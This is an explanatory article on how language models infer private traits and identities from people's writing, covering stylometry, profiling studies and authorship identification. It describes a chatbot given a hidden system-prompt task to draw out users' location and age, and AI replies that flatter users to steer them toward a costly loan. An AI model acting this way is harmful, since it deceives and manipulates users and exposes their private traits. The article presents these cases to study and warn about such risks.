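# Privacy and manipulation risks of AI that profiles people from their writing

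## What writing reveals, and how a profile is put to use

Profiling from text means working out facts about a person from what they write and how they write it. By the 1960s, statisticians were doing this to work out who wrote disputed documents, and psychologists and advertisers later used similar methods to guess people's personalities. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can profile people from almost any text, and a chatbot can act on its guesses within the same conversation. The guesses may violate the writer's privacy by revealing things they never chose to tell anyone, and whoever holds the guesses may use them to manipulate the writer.

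Suppose someone sends a chatbot this message at three in the morning: "cant sleep again, on at 6 and the wee one's got a temperature. any way to get paid early this month?? dont want to ask my mum".

The message states little, but a reader can infer that the writer has a small child, works early shifts, is short of money and tired, and is probably worried. "Wee one" suggests Scotland or Northern Ireland. Guessing unstated traits like these is called attribute inference. If the chatbot can search the web, or belongs to a company that already holds the customer's records, it can check these guesses against a postcode or a forum account with the same username, which is called cross-referencing. Many chatbots also have a memory, which stores information about the user between conversations. The stated and inferred information it keeps makes up a profile. The chatbot then changes its reply to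 fit the profile, which is called tailoring. The reply might be three short, kind sentences on how to ask payroll for an advance, or it might equally be a warm recommendation of an expensive loan, at an hour when the user is too tired to compare rates.

Errors carry through the same steps. The writer may be an aunt who is babysitting and comes from New Zealand, where people also say "wee". If a wrong guess is saved to memory, it looks like any other saved fact a month later.

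### Style signals and content signals

The missing apostrophes and the doubled question mark are style signals, which come from how the message is written, while the shift, the child and the money are content signals, which come from what it says. Some clues are both. Using "wee" instead of "little" is a choice of style, but it also points to a place almost as directly as naming a town would.

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, has relied heavily on function words. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) lists these as auxiliary verbs, prepositions, determiners, pronouns and conjunctions, in contrast to the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry most of a text's topic. Every text needs function words, and writers seldom choose them with much thought, yet they can help identify who wrote a text. *Authorship identification under domain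 shift* (Wang, 2026) reviews an experiment in which eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics. Given two candidate authors, a program picked the right one 81.5% of the time from 60 function words, and 88.1% from 50 function words and eight punctuation marks.

A writer's style changes with the subject. Wang describes a study of two Greek journalists who covered both politics and culture, in which four of the ten frequent function words shifted significantly with the subject. Researchers can also credit style for results that come from content. On a large set of Amazon reviews, a system given only content words recognised authors about as well as one given text with the content words masked (0.795 against 0.786, where 1 is perfect). *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) explains that people return to the same topics, so a system trained to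 recognise authors may be learning topics instead. Wang reports that one model trained on Reddit posts scored 0.79, on a measure where 0.5 is chance, when it compared authors from anywhere on the site. It scored 0.58 when the different authors came from the same conversation and topic no longer helped.

Most systems use both sorts of signal, partly because nobody has found a clean way to separate them and partly because the mixture often suits the profiler. According to *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026), neural networks have replaced word counts as the best method of authorship attribution (identifying who wrote a text), but they still tend to tie authors to their topics. This is a problem when the profiler is trying to recognise a writer who has changed the subject, but topic is useful for working out where a writer lives,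 since a remark about the local trams is better evidence of that than punctuation.

### Profiling before language models

The classic case in stylometry is the *Federalist Papers*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to twelve of them. Their prose is hard to tell apart, and their sentences in the undisputed papers average 34.55 and 34.59 words. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, therefore counted small words and avoided words like "war", whose rate depends on an essay's topic. The best word they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

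The word "upon" helps tell Hamilton from Madison because Hamilton used it far more often. If a word turns up at random, λ times per essay on average, the Poisson distribution gives a chance of e^(−λ) that an essay lacks it. For "upon" in a 2,000-word essay, λ is 6 for Hamilton and 1/3 for Madison, so the chances are about 0.25% and 72%. An essay without "upon" is therefore nearly 300 times more likely under Madison's habits than under Hamilton's. Real authors vary their rates from piece to piece, so Mosteller and Wallace also fitted the negative binomial, a distribution with a thicker tail, which makes such odds less extreme.

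In one of their analyses, they chose and weighted words using about half of the papers of known authorship and tested the result on the other half, because words that distinguish authors well in the sample used to choose them usually do worse on other texts. They attributed all twelve disputed papers to Madison. The problem was made easier by having only two candidates and plenty of known writing by each.

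Psychologists applied word counts to a vaguer question, what the writer is like. Their best-known tool is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program by James Pennebaker and colleagues that counts words in categories such as pronouns, social words and negative emotions. The links it finds are real but weak. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) repeated many of the standard tests on texts whose writers had filled in questionnaires. People who scored high on neuroticism used more negative emotion words (a correlation of 0.19), and extraverts used more positive ones (0.096). A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people. That can be interesting across two thousand essays but is nearly useless for judging one person from one essay. The effects of genre can also be mistaken for those of personality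 or gender. Wang cites a study of weblogs in which diary entries favoured "I" and commentary favoured the third person, which explained patterns that looked like differences between men and women.

Social media supplied more data, much of it not writing. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a 2013 study in which Michal Kosinski and colleagues inferred gender, sexual orientation, race, religion and political views from Facebook "likes" alone. The following year Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, paid a few hundred thousand American voters to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. The app also gave access to their friends' accounts, possibly 87 million in all, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Its chief executive said the firm could predict "the personality of every single adult in the United States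 of America" and tailor its messages to match.

It is still disputed whether any of this affected votes. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, reported on its investigation in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO wraps up Cambridge Analytica investigation*, it found that the firm had bought large amounts of commercial data, mostly on US voters, combined this with Kogan's data, and built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools. *UK Information Commissioner confirms Cambridge Analytica was a storm in a teacup* quotes the letter's remark that the firm's own staff worried about their leaders' public statements. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reports that the regulator considered the models exaggerated and probably inaccurate. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member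 of the parliamentary sub-committee that first requested the findings objected that the letter answered a narrow set of questions and left out newer evidence, such as a Channel 4 News report on the Trump campaign's efforts to deter African-American voters.

Susser and colleagues call it incontrovertible that the methods worked "at some level", but later call the extent of the effect a mystery. The second judgement is safer. The regulator's findings are good reason to distrust the sales pitch, but a regulator cannot measure an effect on voters by inspecting a firm's data and software. Measuring it requires comparing people who received tailored messages with similar people who received ordinary ones, which researchers have since done with AI-written messages.

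### What language models changed

Older trait prediction needed a training set, a large collection of texts by people whose traits the researchers already knew, and such collections were scarce. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Memorization* only one commonly used English source with reliable labels, a yearly competition whose texts were often tweets and whose labels were mostly age and gender. A program trained on those texts could guess age and gender from tweets, but predicting a new trait required a new collection.

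Staab and colleagues profiled writers without a labelled training set. They put the comments of 520 Reddit users into a fixed prompt and asked nine language models to infer eight traits, including location, income and place of birth. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine, though newer models have long since overtaken it, and its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In their best-known example, a user complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, because a hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre particularly associated with that city. An older classifier would have needed labelled posts from Melbourne drivers to make this link, but GPT-4 had learned it from its general training text. Knowledge that a model can use without searching is called parametric knowledge.

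The work also cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling and took 1/240 of the time. Because the comparison is with people reading profiles, it does not show that language models are cheaper to run than older classifiers, which cost almost nothing per text once built. But language models remove the cost of building a separate classifier for each trait and each kind of text, so anyone with access to a general-purpose model can now ask about any trait they can name.

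### Who does the profiling

Staab and colleagues describe two profilers. One is a stranger who has scraped someone's posts from a forum or obtained their private messages from a leak. The stranger sees only what the person has already written.

A profiler who runs a chatbot can ask questions. A business that builds a product on someone else's model writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. The prompt can give the model a public task, such as being a helpful travel assistant, and a hidden one, such as finding out where the user lives. At every turn, the model then writes a private note on what it has learned and a friendly reply that draws out more. Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play both sides and told the simulated users to reveal nothing private. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses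 at location, age and sex were right 59% of the time. This shows that the method can work, but not how often it would work on real people, who may be more careless or more suspicious than simulated users.

The company that provides the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is in a different position from either, because it may hold months of one person's conversations about health, work and family, and it has ordinary reasons to learn from them, such as making answers more useful. Profiling can also happen without anyone requesting it, because a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including the user's spelling and slang. Its answers can therefore vary with what the user appears to be. A rule against hidden instructions would cover the dishonest travel assistant but not this kind of profiling.

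### How good a guess is

Precision is the share of a system's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of findable people that the system finds. A system that guesses only when the evidence is strong will usually have high precision and low recall, while one that also guesses on weak evidence will usually have low precision and high recall.

Precision and recall both depend on which trait the system is looking for, and precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the trait is. If 200 of 10,000 users have a gambling problem, the base rate is 2%. A system that flags 180 of those 200 has a recall of 90%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other users, that adds 490 people. Of the 670 people flagged, 180 have the problem, so the system's precision is 27%. If half of all users had a gambling problem, the same error rates would give a precision of 95%.

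This is a reason to be careful with headline figures such as the 85% above. Staab and colleagues scored the models only on traits that human readers could work out from the profile with reasonable certainty. The figure therefore applies to people whose posts reveal the trait, but a profiler who runs the same prompt on everybody will also collect guesses about people whose posts don't. How much that matters depends on the use. An advertiser can tolerate a list that is three-quarters wrong, since a wasted advertisement costs little. But a person whom a lender or an employer has wrongly marked as a gambler is harmed by the error, and may never learn of it.

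### Adaptation, persuasion and manipulation

Doctors and teachers adapt what they say to their listeners all day, and a chatbot that answers a tired parent briefly is doing the same. Tailoring a reply is not wrong in itself, but some of the ways a tailored reply can influence its reader are a problem.

Susser and colleagues distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Persuasion is an open appeal to someone's judgement, through arguments or through incentives they can refuse. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the victim knows it. Manipulation is hidden influence that turns a person's decision-making to someone else's ends without their awareness. Manipulative practices typically exploit a weakness and target a particular person, and a profile can help with both, but on this account hiddenness is the only strictly necessary feature. Manipulation doesn't require false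 beliefs, since bringing up a true fact when someone feels guilty can be enough.

Suppose the chatbot tells the parent that they are obviously devoted and are handling a rotten night better than most people would. The parent recognises the flattery and enjoys it. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which friends wave martinis in front of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. The drinker sees what the friends are doing and can weigh it like any other consideration, so giving in may be foolish but is still the drinker's own choice. Susser and colleagues say the same of guilt trips that the target notices. By that reasoning, flattery is not manipulation when the person recognises it.

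But the parent has noticed only the tone. They may not know that the chatbot chose it because a profile marks them as anxious about their parenting, or that it is meant to make the loan offer in the next message feel like advice from a friend. Susser and colleagues use graphic warnings on cigarette packets to explain this kind of hidden influence. Smokers who see a warning can roughly guess who put it there and why. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to drive smokers to drink, the influence would have been hidden even though the warnings were visible. The chatbot's flattery is hidden in the same way if the parent doesn't know it serves a sale.

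Other theorists define manipulation more broadly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose view Susser and colleagues dispute, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection, whether or not the person can see it. Flattery that works on someone who recognizes it could well count as manipulative under this definition.

The account of hidden influence fits unplanned flattery less well, because Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional. If a model flatters because people in training gave higher ratings to answers that pleased them, there may be no manipulator, but the effect on the parent at three in the morning is the same. For AI systems, it is more useful to define manipulation as influence that exploits a person's weaknesses, usually unnoticed, instead of giving them reasons, whether or not anyone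 intended it.

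## Inferring personal traits from writing

Anyone who wants to exploit a person's weakness has to find it first, and a stranger's writing may be the only evidence available. People seldom state the most useful facts outright, so the profiler has to infer them from remarks the writer did not think of as private.

### From a clue to a trait

The hook-turn comment never names a city, but it contains two clues to where the writer lives. The first is the hook turn, a right turn that drivers make from the left-hand lane after waiting for the lights to change. Melbourne is famous for it, and GPT-4 made that connection. The second is the phrase "my commute", which suggests that the writer lives in the area and isn't a tourist.

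Staab and colleagues prompted the model to act as an expert investigator, presented the task as a guessing game and listed one person's comments with their dates. They did not tell the model which clues to look for. For each trait, it had to reason step by step and then give its three best guesses. It could name any place as the writer's location but had to choose the writer's income from five bands.

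They also published invented comments that closely resemble the real ones, with clues that reveal traits in different ways. One writer remembers watching the moon landing in first grade, so they were about six in 1969, and the date of the comment gives their approximate age. A Swiss student mentions having to do "RS" before university, and is probably male because RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men. Another writer complains about people who behave as if they own the hawker centres, and uses the particles "la" and "leh". Both the mention of hawker centres, a content signal, and the particles, a style signal, suggest Singapore.

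### The arithmetic of weak signals

One mention of a hook turn nearly settles the question, but most clues only make a trait somewhat more likely. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining them, and it is simplest in odds, where a 1% chance is 1 to 99. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often people with the trait produce the clue than people without it. The rule is to multiply:

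posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of clue 1 × likelihood ratio of clue 2 × …

The prior odds come from the base rate, before anyone has read a word. The posterior odds take the clues into account.

Coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, affects about 1% of people. Suppose a writer asks which supermarket bread has no wheat, complains about a restaurant's menu, mentions stomach aches, takes their own snacks on trips and knows a lot about flour. Suppose also that each of these is three times as common among people with the disease. If the five clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. Odds of 1 to 99 become 243 to 99, which is a probability of about 71%.

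But these clues overlap. Someone who bakes for a coeliac daughter, or who has given up wheat to lose weight, might easily write all five, so a reader who has seen two of them learns little from the rest. If the five together give only as much information as two independent clues, they multiply the odds by 9, which makes the posterior odds 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A profiler who counted every clue in full would report 71%, although about eleven in twelve such people would not have the trait.

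The mistake matters most for rare traits. If half the population had the disease, the estimated probability would be 90% with two clues and 99.6% with five, a difference few people would notice. Leaving out contrary evidence can cause a similar error. If the writer had also once mentioned enjoying a beer and a pizza, and that remark were a tenth as common among people with the disease as among people without it, the 71% estimate would fall to about 20%.

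A language model writes a guess and a reason, without visibly doing this multiplication. Five clues make a more impressive reason than two, whether or not they overlap. Models do seem to have learned useful base rates. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census facts about foreign-born residents of New York, such as their occupation, income and district, and asked it to guess another. It did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer. On place of birth, income and sex, it almost matched a classifier the researchers had trained on about 100,000 census records.

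### Age, sex, work and home

The Reddit experiment by Staab and colleagues was the first broad test of language models on this task. They drew their 520 users from 381 forums that were likely to contain personal details, including forums for particular cities and US states. The researchers read the comments themselves, labelled whatever they could work out about each user, and treated those labels as the correct answers. They could also see the forums' names and search the web for hard cases, while the models were given only the comments. Two labellers labelled the same quarter of the data and agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both felt reasonably sure of.

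GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Both figures cover only the 1,066 cases in which the labellers were sure enough of the trait, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible (eight traits for each of 520 users).

A good score also has to be higher than what a program would get by always giving the most common answer. In a group that is 70% men, a program that always answers "male" is right 70% of the time. The clearest test used 1,900 Twitter users from an earlier competition, half of them women, with 100 tweets each. GPT-4 correctly identified the sex of 90.2% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. The best specialised program in the competition had scored 82.2% on a different sample.

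Because the Reddit profiles describe real people, Staab's team did not release them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues offered a public substitute, *SynthPAI*. They used language models to write comment threads in which 300 invented people argue with one another, then, with a model's help, added more than 4,700 trait labels to the roughly 7,800 comments. GPT-4 recovered about 78% of the traits. The true traits are known with unusual certainty because the researchers wrote the profiles, but the synthetic comments may make the task too easy. Comments a model writes as a rich 45-year-old chief executive will match its stereotype of such men more closely than a real executive's comments would, and another model with the same stereotype can use it to recover the profile.

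In all of these tests, the model had a fixed list of traits to look for. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AutoProfiler, which works without a list and splits the job among four AI agents. A strategist decides what to do next, and a retriever downloads the user's posts in batches of ten. An extractor proposes traits, each with its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A summariser merges these into the profile and removes duplicates and contradictions. The process repeats until no posts remain.

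Du and colleagues ran the profiling system on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each, and it produced about 86 traits per person. One was a man's height, inferred from his worry about fitting into a Mazda Miata. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferences and accepted every one with a confidence score of 4 or 5, which made up 98% of the total. The check shows that the posts supported the inferences, but the users never confirmed them, so an inference based on a joke or lie would have passed.

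Their Twitter test used better evidence. They masked names, places and numbers in tweets by academics and doctoral students, then compared the inferred traits with the writers' own homepages and professional profiles. Between 88% and 91% of the traits inferred with GPT-4 or GPT-5 were correct. At 90% accuracy, a profile of 86 traits would contain eight or nine false ones, and a reader couldn't tell from the profile which they were.

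| Trait | GPT-4 with one prompt, real Reddit comments | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler, SynthPAI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 78.9% |

The two columns come from different data, so the gap between them does not measure progress. It is also unclear whether AutoProfiler's four agents are better than the single prompt they are meant to improve on. In Du and colleagues' own comparison on SynthPAI, AutoProfiler with GPT-4 averaged 87% over the eight traits and Staab's single prompt averaged 78%. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o in *GraphProfiler* and got 88.3% for AutoProfiler and 88.7% for the single prompt. AutoProfiler's scores are close in the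 two comparisons, but the single prompt scored about 11 points higher in the second. A newer model or a more lenient way of matching answers could explain that increase.

Khan and colleagues also tested age and sex on 208 real Reddit users who displayed these facts next to their usernames. After they removed comments that stated the answer directly, the single prompt was right 92.1% of the time and AutoProfiler 57.0%. AutoProfiler failed to finish for 64 users, mostly those with very long histories, but even among users for whom every method produced an answer, it was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the single prompt. This is stronger evidence than labels from human readers because the users supplied the facts themselves, but it covers only two traits, both among the easier ones to infer.

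Larger models are generally better at inferring personal traits from writing, but size doesn't reliably predict accuracy across models from different developers. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy rose with size among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

### Personality

Public records don't list people's personalities, so researchers usually treat questionnaire scores as ground truth. The questionnaire is most often one for the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers then measure how closely a model's scores follow the questionnaire's.

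The agreement is usually modest. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read people's Facebook posts and found an average correlation of 0.29, about as good as that of programs trained specifically for the task. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT-4 that found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40. These correlations are somewhat higher than those from the word-count methods of earlier decades.

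Converting a correlation into a rate of correct classifications makes it easier to compare with guessing. If the model's scores and the questionnaire's both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the model places a person on the correct side of the average with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is about 59% for r = 0.29 and 63% for r = 0.40, compared with 50% by chance. The nine-point gain at r = 0.29 might be useful across millions of readers, but not for choosing between two job applicants.

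Some studies instead report the percentage of correct predictions, which can make a model look better than it is if most people fall into one class. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) criticises earlier studies for not reporting how many people fell into each class. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the model did better than always guessing the most common class.

Two recent studies of spoken language disagree sharply. In one, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-5 mini, transcripts of interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation between the models' personality scores and the speakers' questionnaire scores exceeded 0.27, and some were negative. When the researchers sorted the scores into low, moderate and high, agreement was close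 to chance. The models rated too many people as agreeable and conscientious.

In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries for personality. The scores' agreement with the speakers' questionnaires was at least as strong as established benchmarks, such as the usual agreement between a person's own ratings and someone else's ratings of them. The University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what’s on your mind*, opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family does, but later says that the study did not test AI against friends or family.

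The methods may explain much of the difference. Zhu's team used a ten-item questionnaire with two items per trait, and errors in measuring the traits lower any correlation. They also removed punctuation and common function words before the models read the text, which took out many of the style signals. Wright's team got its best results by averaging the scores of several models, which cancelled out some of their errors. A stream of thought may also reveal more about personality than an interview about a bad month at work. The better result shows what is possible with suitable text and several models, but a profiler with a few forum posts would probably get a result closer to the Facebook figure.

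Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release, describes a study in which 70 people and seven language models described themselves in German. Each model answered ten times, making 140 texts in total. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the personality behind each text. Both groups could draw conclusions about personality, but the chatbots rated the human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human raters did. The release reports that people were 83% accurate and chatbots 67% accurate at telling human texts from AI texts, which does not measure how well either group judged personality.

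A model's stated confidence in the traits it infers is a poor guide to their accuracy. According to the news service 360info, ChatGPT often reported high confidence in personality estimates based on too little text. AutoProfiler's confidence scores looked excellent, but the researchers had checked them against what the posts supported. No single comment supports a score for neuroticism as directly as a comment about a cramped car supports a guess about height.

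### Mental health, religion, politics and sexual orientation

For mental health, ground truth can be a diagnosis or a person's own account of their symptoms, which measure different things. Wright and colleagues found that the personality scores their models produced also predicted mental health outcomes, including, according to the University of Michigan, whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. Such an association can be real without being a reliable test for individuals. To use it on one person, a profiler would need to know how many people without a diagnosis the same score would flag, and the university's account does not include that figure.

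*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* describes a method that uses self-reported symptoms. Each day, participants spent about a minute on video describing the day's most significant event, in around 120 words. Six models, including GPT-5, rated the transcripts for tendencies such as negative emotion and detachment, and the researchers compared the ratings with an 81-item questionnaire from the same day. Agreement would mean that a model can tell how someone says their day went, but not that it can diagnose an illness.

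*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether exchanges written by current AI assistants reveal a user's physical health, religion or money troubles. The researchers gave the assistants sets of stored memories from invented users. To some sets, they added three records that suggested a sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism, Islam or financial distress. The assistant then answered a routine message about a hotel, a flight or a dinner on the user's behalf, and a second model read the exchange and guessed the fact. The researchers could check the guesses because they had planted the facts themselves. They subtracted the rate at which the second model named the same fact when the records were absent, so the results measure only its improvement over guessing.

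When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact less than 1% of the time. The second model's top guess still identified it in 21.0%, 14.6% and 13.0% of cases respectively, after the subtraction. The second model had up to five sampled replies, and one revealing reply was enough to count. Without the privacy instructions, the figure for GPT-6.1-Sol was 35.8%. The clues were ordinary requests, such as less salt for someone with high blood pressure or a room with a small fridge for someone with diabetes.

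The percentages show that a current model needs little text to infer a secret, but they do not measure how often people's own writing reveals one, because these replies came from assistants that knew the secret and were trying to be helpful. The same clue in a request can also have several explanations. A guest who orders a non-alcoholic drink may be pregnant, Muslim, or driving home.

The evidence on politics is weaker. Political views are not among the eight traits that Staab and colleagues tested or the ten in InferPriv. The 2013 Facebook study inferred them from "likes" rather than writing, and liking a candidate's page comes close to stating a preference. Any reader can tell the politics of someone who argues about elections online. Inferring the politics of someone who writes only about gardening would be harder and more intrusive. A fair test would check guesses about such people against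 how they say they vote, and compare the accuracy with that of always guessing the most popular party.

Research on inferring sexual orientation has also mostly used data other than writing. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a 2018 systematic review, found seven studies, which relied on friendship networks, profile fields, likes, check-ins and photographs. In the best-known work, described in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Wang and Kosinski trained a classifier on faces in pictures from social media profiles, using self-reported orientation as ground truth. The classifier was 81% accurate for men and 71% accurate for women.

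As in the gambling example, a low base rate makes 81% less useful than it sounds. If 5% of the men in a group are gay, and a classifier correctly labels 81% of the gay men and 81% of the straight men, only roughly 18% of the men it labels gay will be gay. A program that answered "straight" every time would be correct for 95% of the men. None of these figures measures how well a language model could infer sexual orientation from text.

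### What a careful reader could have found

One objection is that much of this is just reading. Anyone who knows Melbourne can place the hook turn, and the user posted the comment in public. The Reddit experiment supports this objection more than its headline result suggests. Staab and colleagues graded the difficulty of their 1,184 labels from 1 to 5, and 872 of them, nearly three quarters, fell into the two easiest grades. Human readers also supplied the ground truth, so the experiment could hardly have shown a model inferring what no human could. The closest evidence comes from 51 labels that the readers had needed a forum's name to work out, many of which GPT-4 inferred from the comments alone.

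Hardly anyone used to read other people's writing to infer their personal traits. A jealous former partner might have spent an evening on one person's comments, but no lender or political campaign could have done it for everybody. Labelling the 520 profiles by hand took 112 hours, which the researchers valued at about $2,250. GPT-4 went through them in 27.5 minutes for about $20. At those rates, a million profiles would cost under $40,000 with GPT-4, while a person would need about 215,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work.

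Models have a larger advantage over human readers when a person's writing history is long. The Reddit users in the AutoProfiler test had written about 36,000 words each, and only a few remarks in a history like that can reveal a given trait. Khan and colleagues built a profiler that cites the posts behind each guess, and for a typical real user these came to about 3% of the total. Given only those posts, a model could still infer the trait about half the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. This suggests that writers might be able to hide a trait by rewriting a few posts. But it also means that a human reader would have to get through dozens of irrelevant comments to find each useful one, and the tedium of doing so used to protect people from being profiled.

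I see no good reason to treat such inferences as harmless just because each clue was public. The writer published a remark about traffic. For a few cents, a stranger can now use AI to turn many such remarks into a list of facts that the writer never assembled.

### Harm from right guesses and wrong ones

A correct guess can reveal something the writer had chosen to withhold. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an assistant books a hotel for a work trip and asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The travel coordinator can then guess that the guest has diabetes, and the guest cannot undo the disclosure. Many people try to manage this risk. Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who revealed sensitive matters tended to give few identifying details, which protects them until someone links the account to a named person.

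A wrong guess can do as much damage as a correct one. If a family or a police force punishes people for being gay, a straight man whom a program misclassifies as gay is also in danger, and he may be unable to prove the program wrong. In a milder case, a job applicant rejected because a model gave them a low score for conscientiousness will probably assume that someone else interviewed better. Mainz University reports that some workplaces are already pursuing this kind of assessment, although its reliability remains unclear.

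Asking the model again will not expose the error. When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same interviews, its Big Five scores hardly changed, though they matched the speakers' own answers poorly. Different models also agreed with one another far better than with the speakers. An employer who asked another chatbot for a second opinion would therefore often get the same mistake and might take it for confirmation.

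Peters and Matz found that the models judged several traits more accurately in women and in younger people, so they would make more mistakes about older men. Older men's posts may reveal less, or the training data may have contained less writing like theirs.

How people feel about such guesses depends partly on who will use them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that makes inferences about a person from their ChatGPT history and shows which messages led to each one. In their example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions having a fever again and offers to finish some client work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that the user may feel under pressure to work while ill. That might be right, or the user might just have wanted to get the task done.

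Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 such inferences about themselves. On average they were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to have or use it. People who volunteer their chat histories for a study are probably less guarded than most. Even so, the participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's company using them. Some wanted false inferences corrected or deleted, while others accepted true ones as long as they could decide who else saw them.

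## Naming the author of a single text

Thousands of people may share the traits that a profiler infers from a few posts. The profiler needs a name to attach the profile to one of them, and a language model can sometimes supply it from a single text. Mosteller and Wallace only had to choose between Hamilton and Madison, but current models can name the author of a new text without a web search, writing samples or a list of candidates, by drawing on what they learned about that person in training.

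### Kelsey Piper's tests and the attempts to repeat them

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished column to Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who wrote it. The model named her. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, she explains how she ruled out a leak from her own account. She used a private chat with memory off, and she got the same answer through the API, the interface that programmers use, as did a friend on his own computer.

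The column's subject, a political television series, was a clue that its author writes about politics. Piper therefore tried texts that looked less like her published work: a report on a pupil's progress, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Opus 4.7 named her each time, though it needed about 500 words of the novel. ChatGPT identified her in two of the five texts. Piper gives Google Gemini's guesses for three texts, and all three were wrong.

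Five texts by one prolific journalist are too few to give a success rate, and other people soon tried the same thing. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, who found that Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words to identify her from a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier, and 1,132 words from a more recent science fiction novel. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports another success with a passage from Tom Chivers's 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have memorised the published text.

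Results for less famous writers were mixed. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), a self-described minor internet personality, reports that Opus 4.7 reliably recognised Stevens's writing but said it did not know who Stevens was. Olli Järviniemi, a Finn who has published research on deception by language models, tested the model on three of his own recent texts that had never been on the public internet. His *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* reports that it consistently named him from two 500-word texts in English, and in five of six tries from a 300-word mathematical proof in Finnish.

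Others could not get the model to recognise them. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills reports pasting in a whole published blog post that included the blog's title. The model still did not give the right name, although Mills had been blogging for more than ten years. A reader replied that Opus 4.7 was hopeless at identifying them from their travel writing, even though hundreds of pages of their technical writing were online and they had told it their academic field. One forum user got four right answers from eight texts, but suspected that the model had guessed those from their topics. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 the following month. In the follow-up post *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens reports that it refused more often and never gave the right name.

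### How a model can recognise a writer

A language model learns by predicting the next words in a huge amount of text. Much of that text carries a byline or username, and knowing who is writing makes the next words easier to predict. A model can therefore learn both a person's writing style and facts about their life. Järviniemi lists facts that Opus 4.7 had learned about him: he is Finnish, competed in mathematics, has a doctorate in number theory and posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

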